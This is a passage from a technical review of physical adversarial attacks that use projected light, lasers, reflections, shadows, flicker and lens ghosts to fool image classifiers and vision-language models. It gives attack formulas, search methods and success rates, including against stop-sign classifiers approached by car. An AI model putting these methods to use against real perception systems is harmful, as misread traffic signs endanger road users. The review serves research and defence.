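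The truck also kept an average probability above 80 percent, so a "disrupted" class was not necessarily mislabelled. The other four figurines stayed at nearly 100 percent under every light. They included a car and a horse, the two classes attacked successfully in the first tests, so the outcome depends heavily on the individual object.

### From the projector to the camera

Testing every pattern on real equipment is feasible with five numbers but not with thousands. Later attacks therefore compute the pattern in advance, which requires a way to predict what the camera will record. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, use the following model for their attack, OPAD:

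$$g(x)=V^{(x)}\,\mathcal{M}\big(f(x)\big)+b^{(x)}$$

Here $f(x)$ holds the three colour values sent to the projector for pixel $x$, and $g(x)$ holds the three values the camera records there. The projector's response curve $\mathcal{M}$ converts each stored value into a brightness. The 3-by-3 matrix $V^{(x)}$ gives the contribution of each projected colour to each of the camera's colour channels. It corresponds to the reflectance $R$ in the general camera formula but also allows colours to mix, so projected green may register slightly in the camera's red channel. The offset $b^{(x)}$ is the light that the surface reflects from the rest of the room.

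When an attacker adds pixel noise directly to an image file, a change of eight steps reaches the classifier as a change of eight steps. Suppose the attacker instead adds eight steps to a projected grey of 140 out of 255, and the projector's response is $\mathcal{M}(f)=f^{2.2}$. The projected brightness rises from 26.7 to 30.2 percent of its maximum. If the camera registers 40 percent of this light, the recorded value rises by three and a half steps. On a dark surface, where the camera registers only 5 percent, the value rises by less than half a step, and the change may be lost in rounding.

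Because $V$ differs from place to place, some parts of the pattern also weaken more than others, and their colours shift. On a stop sign, for example, most projected colours come out as shades of red, and only the white lettering and border can turn blue. The classifier therefore receives a pattern that differs from the one computed with its gradient.

Another obstacle is that a projector can only add light, while pixel noise has to brighten some pixels and darken others. Gnanasambandam and colleagues solve this by first lighting the object with uniform grey. The projector can then darken a spot by sending it less light than the grey, down to the level of the room light.

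In OPAD and most later attacks, the grey-lit object counts as the unattacked scene, so measurements of the attack's visibility leave out the grey light, which a person in the room might well notice. Gnanasambandam and colleagues say that most classifiers tolerate such uniform light, but the figurine experiment, which used a much smaller classifier, found clear exceptions.

The model assumes that the recorded value rises in proportion to the light, which ignores the camera's response curve, and it treats each pixel separately, which ignores blur from the lenses. The later model in *VIPA* includes both effects. OPAD deals with blur by applying the same update to every pixel in a small block, often 8 by 8.

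### How the model constrains the attack

OPAD searches for a change in the camera's picture and accepts only changes that the projector can produce. Let $g_0$ be the picture under the uniform grey pattern $f_0$, let $\eta$ be the change that the attack makes to it, and let $S_t$ be the classifier's score for the target label $t$. The search is then

$$\max_{\eta}\; S_t(g_0+\eta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\eta\|\le\alpha,\quad \eta\in\Omega$$

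$$\Omega=\big\{\,V\mathcal{M}(f)-V\mathcal{M}(f_0)\;:\;0\le f\le 1\,\big\}$$

The limit $\alpha$ corresponds to $\epsilon$ in the pixel-norm threat model, but it applies to the picture the camera takes. $\Omega$ is the set of changes the projector can make. For a single pixel, the colours the projector can display form a cube, with one axis each for red, green and blue. The response curve $\mathcal{M}$ rescales the cube along each axis, and $V$ tilts and squashes it into a slanted box. If the surface reflects almost no blue, the box is nearly flat in one direction, and the attacker has almost no control over blue.

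The search alternates between two operations. First, an ordinary attack such as PGD takes a step as if it could edit the picture directly. The program then runs the model backwards to find the projector image that would produce this change, clips its values to between 0 and 1, and runs the model forwards again. The result is as close to the intended change as the clipping allows. Without the second operation, a single-step attack on a real cardigan required colours that the projector couldn't display.

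Gnanasambandam and colleagues estimate the model from six photographs of each scene. Computing the light pattern then takes little longer than computing a digital attack and needs no further feedback from the camera.

### OPAD on real objects

The main experiment used a cardigan, a basketball, a mug and a teddy bear. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried to make two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, label each object as a poncho, wool, a shield or a whiskey jug. With two ways of measuring the size of the change, this gave 64 targeted attacks, of which 31 succeeded. Success depended much more on the object than on the classifier. The attacks succeeded 17 out of 32 times on VGG-16 and 14 out of 32 on ResNet-50. All 16 attacks on the cardigan succeeded, compared with 8 of 16 on the basketball, 4 on the mug and 3 on the teddy bear.

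Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute these differences to how the surfaces respond to light. The target labels probably mattered too. Three of the four successful attacks on the mug were for the whiskey jug, and all three on the teddy bear were for wool, the targets most similar to those objects. But similarity can't explain the cardigan results, since the classifiers also took the cardigan for a shield and a jug every time.

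Another test compared OPAD, which models the surface point by point, with a method originally designed for attacking face recognition, which applies the same colour correction across the whole picture. On one book with 15 target labels, OPAD succeeded on 10, including all 3 on which the simpler method succeeded. The test covers only one object, but its result fits the model's prediction that a single correction can't suit surfaces with different colours.

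On a metal stop sign, the same projected pattern still worked after the camera moved 30 degrees to the side. It failed when the camera zoomed out too far. It also worked across most of the camera's light sensitivity settings, but failed at the highest, where many pixels reached full white and could no longer register the pattern.

The patterns were faint but visible. In the main paper's successful examples, the normalised difference from the grey-lit picture was between 2 and 6 steps out of 255. Turning the book into a "comic book" took less light than turning it into a "pretzel".

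### Which objects a projector can't disguise

Gnanasambandam and colleagues analyse the limits of the attack for a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Let $\theta$ be the weights, and suppose that the total $\theta^{\top}g_0$ is positive for the correct class. To change the label, the projector has to lower the total below zero. According to the model, the most that any pattern can lower it by is

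$$D=\sum_j\Big[w_j^{+}\,z_j+w_j^{-}\,(1-z_j)\Big],\qquad w=V^{\top}\theta$$

Here $z_j$ is the brightness of the grey light at position $j$ in the projected image, on a scale from 0 to 1, while $w_j^{+} = \max(w_j, 0)$ and $w_j^{-} = \max(-w_j, 0)$. The best attack turns the projector off wherever its light supports the correct class and to full brightness wherever its light counts against it. If $\theta^{\top}g_0$ is larger than $D$, no pattern succeeds, however conspicuous. Limiting the pattern's visibility makes the attack harder.

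The surface matters because $V$ multiplies the classifier's weights. Where an object reflects very little projected light to the camera, $w$ is close to zero, and the attacker gains almost nothing from that pixel even if the classifier relies on it heavily. The same is true where a pixel is already at full white. Gnanasambandam and colleagues list a bright red shirt and a shiny apple as hard to attack, and rough surfaces and textiles as easy. They suggest that a defender could exploit this limit by lighting an object's most important features almost to saturation.

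They also claim that OPAD shows "exactly what objects can be attacked and what cannot". This is too strong for the deep networks in their experiments. For a deep network, $\Omega$ still determines which pictures the projector can produce, but not whether any of them fools the network. A search can fail even when such a picture exists, so the 13 failures on the teddy bear don't prove that it is safe.

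### Learning the mapping with a neural network

OPAD's model matches each point in the projected image with one point in the camera's picture. But in a real scene, objects block part of the beam and cast shadows, and light bounces between surfaces. In *SPAA*, Huang and Ling (2020) replace the formula with PCNet, a neural network that learns how a projected image will look to the camera. One part of PCNet shifts and bends the projected image to fit the camera's view, and another predicts the colours. PCNet also receives a mask that marks the places the projector can't reach. Huang and Ling trained it separately for each scene, on 500 pairs of projected images and photographs.

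PCNet also supplies a gradient, which real equipment can't. A projected image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, so measuring the effect of each one with the real projector would take that many photographs for each step of the search. With PCNet connected to the classifier, the program can backpropagate the gradient through both networks to the projected image.

SPAA, the resulting attack, balances success against visibility at each step of its search. If the target label's predicted probability is below 90 percent, or the change to the picture is smaller than a chosen threshold, the search strengthens the attack. Otherwise, it makes the pattern less visible. After 50 steps, it returns the least visible pattern that fooled the classifier in simulation.

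The threshold therefore has the opposite effect to $\epsilon$. It keeps the pattern from becoming too weak, because a change that barely fools the classifier in simulation may not fool it when a real projector and camera are used.

Huang and Ling tested SPAA on 13 scenes with ten target labels each, or 130 targeted attacks per classifier. The table gives success rates in percent and, in the last column, the measured $L_2$ difference between photographs with and without the pattern. The two-step method in the last row first computes an ordinary digital attack on the photograph, then uses a second network to find a projector image that should reproduce it.

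| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA, threshold 5 | 41.5 | 73.1 | 69.2 | 6.3–6.6 |
| SPAA, threshold 7 | 67.7 | 92.3 | 83.1 | 7.6–8.1 |
| SPAA, threshold 9 | 76.2 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 9.3–10.0 |
| SPAA, threshold 11 | 76.9 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 11.2–11.8 |
| Two-step method | 20.0 | 40.8 | 33.9 | 7.4–7.7 |

At the lowest threshold, SPAA succeeds about twice as often as the two-step method and makes a smaller change. This is good evidence that the search should take the projector into account from the start. The digital attack in the two-step method places some of its pattern in shadows, where the projector can't reproduce it.

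The advantage disappears when any wrong label counts as success. Both methods fooled ResNet-18 and VGG-16 in all 13 scenes. They fooled Inception v3 in 11 scenes, and SPAA fooled it in all 13 at higher thresholds. A single coloured square fooled each classifier in only one to three scenes, although its measured change was about 8. The square was chosen by the search that Nichols and Jasper used, but enlarged to 41 by 41 pixels. A simple patch of light is therefore not enough to fool these larger classifiers reliably, at least at this strength.

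On strongly coloured test images, PCNet's predictions differed from the real photographs by 10.5 on average, about as much as the strongest attacks change the picture. The errors are probably smaller for faint patterns, but they help explain why the search needs a safety margin. Huang and Ling also report that SPAA is sensitive to changes in the room's light.

### How room light weakens the pattern

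Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, measured how room light affects patterns projected onto a real stop sign. Their projector could put about 800 lux of white light on the sign. Lux measures the light falling on a given area, and they give about 500 lux for a typical office and about 18,000 for a sunny day. They computed a new pattern for each light level, so the decline in the table comes from the brighter light rather than from using a pattern computed for a different level. The last two columns give the percentage of video frames in which two traffic-sign classifiers failed to recognise the stop sign.

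| Room light (lux) | Projector's maximum as a multiple of room light | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6.7 | 99.96 | 100 |
| 180 | 4.4 | 90.5 | 99.95 |
| 300 | 2.7 | 56.5 | 99.8 |
| 440 | 1.8 | 56.3 | 98.4 |
| 600 | 1.3 | 12.8 | 69.1 |

Brighter surroundings weaken the projected pattern in the picture because the camera shortens its exposure. The camera that Lovisotto and colleagues used to measure the colours reduced its exposure from 33 milliseconds in the darkest setting to 9 in the brightest, so the same projected light contributed about a quarter as much to the picture. On a sunny day, the projector would add little more than 4 percent to the light already on the sign.

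The light level at which the attack stops working differs greatly between the two classifiers. The attack can also work outside the laboratory in dim light. Shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, Lovisotto and colleagues drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres per hour while projecting patterns computed indoors. Both sign classifiers failed throughout the approach, and two object detectors missed the sign in more than 77 percent of frames. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also reports that projections quickly lose their effect in bright conditions, and puts the practical limit at about 400 lux.

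### One plain colour

*Adversarial Color Projection* (Hu, Shi and Tian, 2022) describes AdvCP, an attack that projects one plain colour, rather than a fine pattern, onto all or part of an object. The attacker chooses the colour, its intensity and the corners of the area it covers. A particle swarm, in which many candidate settings move towards the best ones found so far, searches for values that lower the correct label's probability. The search needs only the classifier's answers and probabilities, so this is a black-box attack. A uniform colour avoids most of OPAD's difficulties because the attack doesn't depend on small differences between neighbouring pixels.

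Hu and colleagues report three success rates against ResNet-50:

| Test | Number of images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Colour added to stored ImageNet images | 1,000 | 97.60% |
| Real projection indoors | 74 | 100% |
| Real projection outdoors | 112 | 82.14% |

The outdoor figure corresponds to 92 successes in 112. Neither physical test covers many kinds of object. Hu and colleagues selected the indoor objects, which include a broom, a jersey and a street sign, and the outdoor images all show street signs. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the attack would work on an arbitrary object. The paper also doesn't state the level of room light, which can determine the result, as the stop-sign measurements show.

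AdvCP needs a strong colour to reach its high success rate on stored images. At an intensity of 0.1, it fooled ResNet-50 on 24.6 percent of images. The rate rose to 61.9 percent at 0.3, 85.1 percent at 0.5 and 97.5 percent at 0.8. Hu and colleagues describe the simulation as a "simple linear fusion" of image and colour. If this means a weighted average, an intensity of 0.8 leaves only a fifth of the original contrast in the coloured area. An average can also darken bright pixels, which added light can't do.

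The choice of colour matters less than the name of the attack suggests. Hu and colleagues tried 27 fixed colours on stored images. Magenta fooled the classifier on 98.1 percent of them, and the least effective colour, a medium grey, on 77.8 percent. Much of the effect probably comes from covering or washing out the object. The transfer results fit this explanation, because a colour that hides the object would affect all networks alike, whereas a pattern tuned to one network's weaknesses usually transfers less well. Stored images that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled seven other networks on 53 to 82 percent of attempts. Photographs did so on 91 to 100 percent, though these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 23.

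Hu and colleagues argue that coloured light on a street sign looks natural, and support this with example photographs. Unlike OPAD and SPAA, they don't measure how visible the light is, so the success rates of the three attacks aren't comparable.

### Several classifiers and camera positions

A SPAA pattern suits one classifier and one camera position. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAPAA*, extended it to fool several classifiers with one pattern. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, the search lowers a weighted sum of the scores that the classifiers give to their correct label:

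$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\omega_k\,z_y^{(k)}\big(\hat I\big)$$

Here $\hat I$ is the photograph that PCNet predicts, $z_y^{(k)}$ is classifier $k$'s raw score for the correct label, and $\omega_k$ is its weight. CAPAA also concentrates the pattern on the regions that matter most to the classifiers' decisions. These regions usually lie on the object, so a change of viewpoint is less likely to hide the pattern or move it out of the frame. CAPAA limits the pattern's visibility with a colour-difference score instead of the $L_2$ norm.

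Li and colleagues tested the patterns on ten objects with three classifiers and seven camera settings: the original view, four views from 15 or 30 degrees to either side, and two changes of focal length. But the search used only the original view. CAPAA fooled the classifiers in 82.02 percent of cases, compared with 64.68 percent for SPAA.

Most of this gain of 17 percentage points probably comes from how Li and colleagues tested SPAA. CAPAA's percentages fit 210 trials at each strength (ten objects, seven views and three classifiers), while SPAA's fit 630. For example, SPAA's 68.73 percent at one strength is 433 out of 630 but matches no whole number out of 210. Li and colleagues probably tried each of SPAA's three patterns on all three classifiers, although they describe the comparison as favouring SPAA. If so, SPAA's patterns were also tested on classifiers they hadn't been optimised against,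 while CAPAA had been optimised against all three.

On four classifiers that neither attack had used, CAPAA did only 2 to 4 percentage points better than SPAA. It fooled them in 29 to 58 percent of cases, compared with 27 to 55 percent for SPAA.

Concentrating the pattern on important regions left the success rate unchanged at 82.02 percent but made the patterns less visible. At the strongest setting, the average colour difference fell from 4.66 to 3.83.

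For a pattern to work from many directions, the search has to include those directions. *VIPA* does this with a three-dimensional model of the scene, which predicts how a projected pattern will look from any camera position. The search adds up the loss over 18 views and three classifiers. The table shows success rates in percent for five objects, each photographed from 20 new positions.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
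|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.33 | 7.22 |
| CAPAA | 56.89 | 18.78 |
| VIPA | 74.89 | 32.00 |

In this comparison, SPAA used a separate pattern for each classifier, and CAPAA no longer beat it when any wrong label counted as a success. But CAPAA used one pattern instead of three, and it did better when the attacker wanted a particular label. Its main advantage over SPAA is therefore that it can fool several known classifiers at once. It improves little on SPAA when the camera is in a new position or the classifier is unknown.

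In a further test on three other objects, *VIPA* found that the attack worked better when the search used more views. With one view, 50.7 percent of the photographs from new positions fooled the classifiers. This rose to 79.3 percent with nine views and 90.9 percent with 18. When the attack aimed for a chosen label, success rose from 10.2 to 51.5 percent. These rates may include some errors that the attack didn't cause, because the correct label was whichever one a classifier gave most often under plain grey light, and a view that already produced another label would count as a success.

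Even this attack depends on a controlled scene. The object must stay still from the first measurement to the final projection, and a slight movement often meant starting again. Dark surfaces and complicated shapes, such as a plant with dense leaves, prevented the program from building an accurate model. One failure was a basketball with dark regions, although OPAD had succeeded on a basketball half the time.

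## Lasers, reflections, shadows and flickering light

A projected pattern can contain thousands of separately chosen colours, and the attacker usually has to model the surface and the camera before computing it. Several attacks avoid this work by using a single beam, patch or shadow described by a few numbers. That is few enough for the attacker to search by trial and error, using only the classifier's predicted labels and probabilities.

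### A laser beam

Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laser Beam*, simulate a laser by drawing a straight coloured line across a photograph. Five numbers describe the beam: its wavelength $\lambda$, angle $r$, intercept $b$, width $w$ and intensity. The beam follows the line $y=x\tan r+b$. At full intensity, a pixel at distance $d$ from that line gains the light

$$l=\begin{cases}\tau(\lambda), & d\le w/2\\ \sqrt{w}\,\tau(\lambda)/d^2, & w/2<d\le 5w\\ 0, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

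where $\tau$ converts the wavelength into red, green and blue values. The program adds $l$ to the photograph and cuts off anything above full white. The middle case represents a glow around the beam. For a beam 20 pixels wide, the glow starts at less than 5 percent of the beam's own brightness, so the simulated laser is close to a hard-edged stripe.

The search starts from a random beam and changes one of the beam's parameters at a time, keeping a change if it lowers the correct label's probability. The search often gets stuck, so it restarts from a new random beam. The attack fooled ResNet50 on 72.8 percent of ImageNet photographs with a single start, and on 95.1 percent of 1,000 photographs with up to 200 starts, using 834 queries on average.

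Duan and colleagues also tried fixed beams without any search. A yellow beam 20 pixels wide fooled ResNet50 on 58.9 percent of 1,000 photographs, and a beam one pixel wide on 30.8 percent. They say only that they collected these photographs randomly, whereas their main test used only photographs that ResNet50 labelled correctly. ResNet50's normal accuracy was 78.2 percent, so ordinary errors may account for about 22 percentage points of each figure.

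Some errors seem to come from the beam's colour combined with the object's texture. For example, a king snake under a yellow beam was classified as "corn". In other cases the beam itself resembles a class, such as a candle or a spotlight. This resemblance explains few errors, since even "tennis ball", the label that gained most from green beams, rose only from 0.10 to 2.46 percent of all predictions.

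For the camera tests, Duan and colleagues used three low-power laser pointers. Indoors, they attacked a banana, a conch and a stop sign against a black background and succeeded every time. Outdoors, they attacked a stop sign and succeeded in 77.43 percent of trials. They don't give the number of trials for either test. A rate of 77.43 percent requires at least 164 trials, so the outdoor figure probably counts photographs or video frames of one sign. They acknowledge that the attack is still limited when the scene is moving.

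### Reflected sunlight and torchlight

A mirror can throw a patch of sunlight onto an object, and a coloured sheet and a paper cut-out give the patch its colour and shape. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RFLA*, place the corners of this patch on a circle with centre $(x,y)$ and radius $r$. An angle $a$ determines one corner,

$$p=(x+r\sin a,\; y+r\cos a)$$

and the program can also use the point directly opposite. One angle gives a line, two give a triangle or rectangle, and three give a pentagon or hexagon. Two of the triangle's corners always lie at opposite ends of a diameter, so the triangle is right-angled. With three colour values and an opacity, the attacker controls between eight and ten numbers. A particle swarm searches for values that lower the correct label's probability.

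Wang and colleagues tested the attack on six networks, using the same 1,000 photographs from the 2017 competition that Guo and colleagues used to test ABBA. Lines succeeded on 72 to 89 percent of images, triangles on 97 to 99.5 percent, and rectangles on at least 99 percent. Rectangles optimised against one network, ResNeXt50, fooled the other five on 43 to 60 percent of images.

These rates partly reflect how much of the picture the attacker can cover. The largest allowed rectangle fills half of a square photograph, and the largest hexagon fills about 65 percent. The program also blends the new colour with the old at up to 70 percent opacity, so it can darken pixels, which real light can't do. As a control, Wang and colleagues limited the attack to white triangles and compared the particle swarm with a random search. Random search succeeded on 81.5 percent of images on average and the swarm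 on 95.1 percent, so a patch that fools the classifier is usually easy to find.

For the camera test, Wang and colleagues printed six photographs and lit each with reflected light in eight colours, giving 48 pictures per light source. Sunlight fooled ResNet50 in 81.25 percent of them (39 of 48) and torchlight in 87.5 percent (42 of 48). The attack had exactly the same success rates against two other networks, although the search had used only ResNet50. In the tests on stored images, by contrast, patches lost about half their success when transferred to other networks. The real light may have hidden so much of each picture that the choice of network hardly mattered. A test with real light in arbitrary positions would help to settle this, but they don't report one.

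Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Catoptric Light*, developed a similar attack for use at night ("catoptric" means reflected). They optimised the patch's corners, colour and intensity with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best candidates from each round. They compared the optimised patches with random ones on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 had labelled correctly. The table gives the success rates for triangular patches in percent.

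| Intensity | Random triangle | Searched triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24.5 | 41.9 |
| 0.4 | 53.2 | 69.8 |
| 0.6 | 79.9 | 87.9 |
| 0.8 | 90.2 | 94.9 |

The search contributes most when the light is weak. At an intensity of 0.6, which Hu and Shi chose for their camera tests, it adds only eight percentage points to the success rate. They also tried 27 fixed colours, and even black, which no lamp can project, fooled the classifier on 73.9 percent of images. Much of the attack's success on stored images therefore comes from covering the object.

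The physical attack succeeded on all 30 indoor samples and on 86 of 103 outdoor samples (83.5 percent). The indoor objects included a bonnet and a plastic bag, and the outdoor ones were all street signs. The attack used coloured lamps, so these results apply to coloured light generally and are weak evidence about natural reflections. The outdoor photographs also fooled seven other ordinary networks on 96.5 to 100 percent of attempts, compared with 47 to 77 percent for stored images. The tests with printed photographs showed the same pattern.

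### Shadows

A shadow is the one attack here that only removes light. In Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, the shadow is a triangle, which the attacker describes with six numbers, two for each corner. Like ALA, the program changes only the lightness channel $L$ of the Lab colour space, here for pixels that lie both inside the triangle and on the sign:

$$L'=k\,L,\qquad 0<k<1$$

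The attacker measures $k$ from an ordinary shadow on the target instead of finding it by search. The average $k$ in 400 photographs from a shadow dataset was 0.43. At that value, only about 15 percent of the light remains on a light grey surface.

Zhong and colleagues leave colour unchanged in their simulated shadows because the two colour channels in the shadow photographs kept 99 and 90 percent of their values. But their lightness values go above 100, which suggests they used the common 8-bit coding of Lab, where 128 means no colour. In that coding, a high percentage can hide a large loss of colour. For example, if a shadow halves the strength of a colour 60 steps from neutral, the stored value falls from 188 to 158, which is still 84 percent of the original. The simulated shadows are therefore probably too colourful, as the dark areas in ALA's pictures were.

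The gradient is unreliable here because a pixel is either inside or outside the triangle, and a tiny movement of a corner usually changes nothing. Zhong and colleagues used a particle swarm instead, with up to four restarts. They tested the attack on two classifiers, Lisa-CNN for American traffic signs and Gtsrb-CNN for German ones, after removing photographs of signs that were already dark.

| Shadow coefficient $k$ | Lisa-CNN, success (average queries) | Gtsrb-CNN, success (average queries) |
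|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% (27) | 97.4% (98) |
| 0.43 | 98.2% (91) | 90.5% (127) |
| 0.70 | 72.7% (293) | 66.7% (343) |

At the darkest setting, the search needed only 27 queries on average to fool Lisa-CNN, which suggests that many triangles would work. The paper has no comparison with a random shadow, so the benefit of the search is unknown. Nine-sided shadows raised success rates by only two to seven points over triangles.

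To make the attack work in front of a camera, Zhong and colleagues optimise the average result over copies of the picture with randomly varied brightness, viewing angle, motion blur and $k$. This technique, called expectation over transformation, is common in physical attacks. They then run the search again to strengthen the wrong label they found, so that it stays the same from frame to frame.

In an outdoor video filmed while approaching a 25 speed-limit sign with a shadow cast on it, the classifier misread all 220 frames and gave the limit as 35 in 95.9 percent of them. In a dark stairwell lit by a torch, it was tested on four speed-limit signs, with 100 frames for each. It misread every frame for three signs and 95 percent for the fourth. The most common wrong label appeared in 71 to 93 percent of frames, depending on the sign. The five videos amount to only five trials, all with speed-limit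 signs.

Outdoors, the shadow also moves with the sun. In a simulation with eight German speed-limit signs, a shadow designed for 8:30 a.m. caused errors for dozens of seconds to several minutes. These durations fit the geometry, since the sun's direction changes by a quarter of a degree per minute, which moves the shadow of an object one metre from the sign by about four millimetres.

The attack needs one strong light source, because a second lamp would fill in the shadow. The sun's apparent width of half a degree also limits how far the object casting the shadow can be from the sign, because the shadow's edge softens by about nine millimetres for every metre between them. Hu and Shi argue that the object has to be very close to the sign, where people can easily notice it.

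### Stripes from flickering light

Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, so each row of the sensor starts collecting light slightly later than the row before. If a lamp changes brightness during this process, the picture shows bright and dark stripes. A red, green and blue lamp produces coloured stripes. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) calculate which sequence of flashes will make a classifier give a chosen label.

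Let $f(t)$ be the lamp's brightness at time $t$, and let row $y$ collect light from $t_y$ to $t_y+t_e$, where $t_e$ is the exposure time. The recorded light is

$$I(x,y)=I_{\text{amb}}(x,y)+I_{\text{sig}}(x,y)\,g(y),\qquad g(y)=\frac{1}{t_e}\int_{t_y}^{t_y+t_e} f(t)\,dt$$

$I_{\text{amb}}$ is the scene under room light alone, and $I_{\text{sig}}$ is what the attacker's lamp adds at full brightness. The factor $g$ depends only on the row, so every stripe runs across the whole picture. Sayles and colleagues also correct for the camera's response curve, which many of the simulations above leave out.

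A long exposure removes the stripes because neighbouring rows collect almost the same light. The phone in the experiment started a new row about every 10 microseconds and took 30 milliseconds to scan all 3,024. At an exposure of 1/2000 second, each row averages the lamp's light over the time 50 rows take to start, so the picture can hold about 60 distinct stripes. At 1/250 second, the average covers 400 rows, and the picture can hold only seven or eight. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 second.

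This attack is more demanding than the others because its search needs the classifier's gradients and a model of the camera, and adjusts several hundred brightness values for each colour. The attacker can't know when someone will take the picture, so the stripes may appear at any height. The search therefore averages the loss over random vertical offsets, as well as different viewpoints and colour errors.

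Sayles and colleagues found that they couldn't choose target labels at random, so they first ran a short untargeted attack to find labels that suited the stripes. They discarded any that were too similar to the true label and targeted the rest. In simulated attacks, ResNet-101 classified a coffee mug as "perfume" in 99 percent of trials and as a "ping-pong ball" in 79 percent. It classified a rifle as a "bow" in 76 percent but as "binoculars" in only 35 percent.

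With a real lamp and phone, the classifier labeled the mug "perfume" in 84 percent of 167 photographs taken at 1/2000 second, and in 72 percent of 194 photographs taken at 1/750 second. The camera position varied across the photographs. The classifier labeled a second object "whistle" in 79 percent of cases. These are good results for a targeted physical attack, but they come from very few objects.

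The attack also weakens as the room gets brighter, and Sayles and colleagues expect it to be useful mainly in dim or controlled indoor light. A camera on automatic settings usually uses a long exposure in a dim room, but the experiment used short exposures more typical of bright daylight. The attacker's lamp alone would therefore have to be bright enough to make the camera shorten its exposure.

The claim that people can't see the flicker also needs testing with observers, and the paper doesn't report such a test. Individual flashes are far too short to see, but the sequence repeats only about 33 times a second. If the lamp were much brighter in one half of the sequence than the other, many people might notice.

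### Ghost images in the lens

A strong light near the edge of a photograph often produces faint coloured polygons elsewhere in the picture. These polygons, called ghosts, form when a little of the light bounces between the glass surfaces inside the lens before it reaches the sensor. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) point a projector at the camera and use a ghost to place a pattern over an object in the picture. The projector can stand to one side, and none of its light has to fall on the object.

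Each ghost has a simple relation to its source. If $A$ is the position of the light source in the image and $O$ is the image centre, the ghost appears at

$$G=O-\frac{A-O}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a constant for that ghost. With $\rho=2$, for example, the ghost is on the opposite side of the centre and half as far away. The source can lie outside the visible picture.

The camera's automatic exposure helps the attacker. If the projector sends light $\mathcal{I}$ to the camera and the surroundings send $\mathcal{I}_{\text{env}}$, the rest of the picture darkens by the factor

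$$\gamma=\frac{\mathcal{I}_{\text{env}}}{\mathcal{I}+\mathcal{I}_{\text{env}}}$$

Man and colleagues estimate that the attack needs about a third more light from the projector than from the surroundings to succeed every time. The ghost then covers a picture of the object at only 43 percent of its original brightness.

Distance limits how detailed the pattern can be, because the beam spreads out and less of it enters the lens. Man and colleagues tested patterns of 32 by 32 cells at one metre, 16 by 16 at two, and so on down to 2 by 2 at five. Their formula gives a slower decline, to about 8 by 8 at four metres and 6 by 6 at five. The equipment may therefore be capable of more at long range than their results show.

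An attacker who knows the camera but not the classifier can project a small picture of another traffic sign. In the laboratory, the classifier then labelled an empty background as a sign in 41 percent of trials at one metre and 10 percent at five. Getting an existing sign classified as a different one was harder, and success fell with distance from 33 percent to zero. Patterns optimised with the classifier's gradients did much better, especially at longer distances.

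Outdoors, Man and colleagues placed a camera on the front of a car, about four metres from the projector, and tried to make the classifier misclassify one traffic sign as another. They don't report the number of trials.

| Time | Light level (lux) | Success, all changes of sign | Stop sign to "yield" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Dusk | 4,000 | 51% | 100% |
| Night, headlights on | 30 | 42.9% | 100% |

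The overall outdoor rates are about 30 percentage points below the laboratory result at the same distance. Man and colleagues used the laboratory's colour model without recalibrating it.

The attack also worked on two other cameras. On one with a simpler lens, it created a false sign in 75 percent of trials at one metre and 12.5 percent at four metres. On a home security camera, where the goal was any wrong label, all 60 attempts succeeded, using ten patterns for each of six pictures on a monitor. That goal is easy, since in simulation a ghost of one uniform colour was enough for half of ImageNet images. The experiments don't include a moving camera, which is much harder to attack because the ghost has to cover the object almost exactly.

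### Torchlight against vision-language models

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues extended this line of work to vision-language models. As in the reflected-light attack, the patch's corners lie on a circle, but three independent angles let it be any triangle. The attack has nine parameters: the circle's centre and radius, three colour values and the three angles. A genetic algorithm tries 50 triangles at a time for up to 200 rounds, searching for ones that lower the correct label's probability and spread the remaining probability over many wrong labels.

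The patch is much smaller than in the reflected-light tests. Its radius can't exceed a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so even the largest triangle covers about 5 percent of a square photograph. It still misled all four CLIP models on most photographs. The simulation mixes the colour with the picture at 50 percent opacity, so it too can darken pixels. The paper has no comparison with random triangles.

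For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran the shadow attack on the same photographs. It lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 3 to 16 points, although it had fooled small traffic-sign classifiers almost every time.

They then asked six models questions about the attacked pictures, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original pictures | With the triangle |
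|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 3 |
| BLIP-2, CLIP image encoder | 63 | 6 |
| BLIP-2, EVA-CLIP image encoder | 54 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 15 |

Zhao and colleagues call this a transfer attack, but the search used the same image encoders as these models, so the results are weaker evidence about models with unknown encoders. The six models are also small by current standards, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the tests included no large commercial models.

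For the physical test, the researchers shone a torch through a coloured sheet and a triangular cut-out and filmed everyday objects for five to seven seconds. They give success rates for individual videos but no overall rate, so the attack's reliability with a real camera remains unclear. With stored images, OpenAI's CLIP had been the easiest model to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest, but in the videos the attack worked better on EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than on OpenAI's model. A model's resistance to simulated light may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to real light.

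The physical evidence for image captioning and visual question answering consists of selected failures. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase or a computer mouse for a remote control.

### Visibility, daylight and choice of label

| Attack | What a bystander sees | Light conditions in the camera tests | Wrong label |
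|---|---|---|---|
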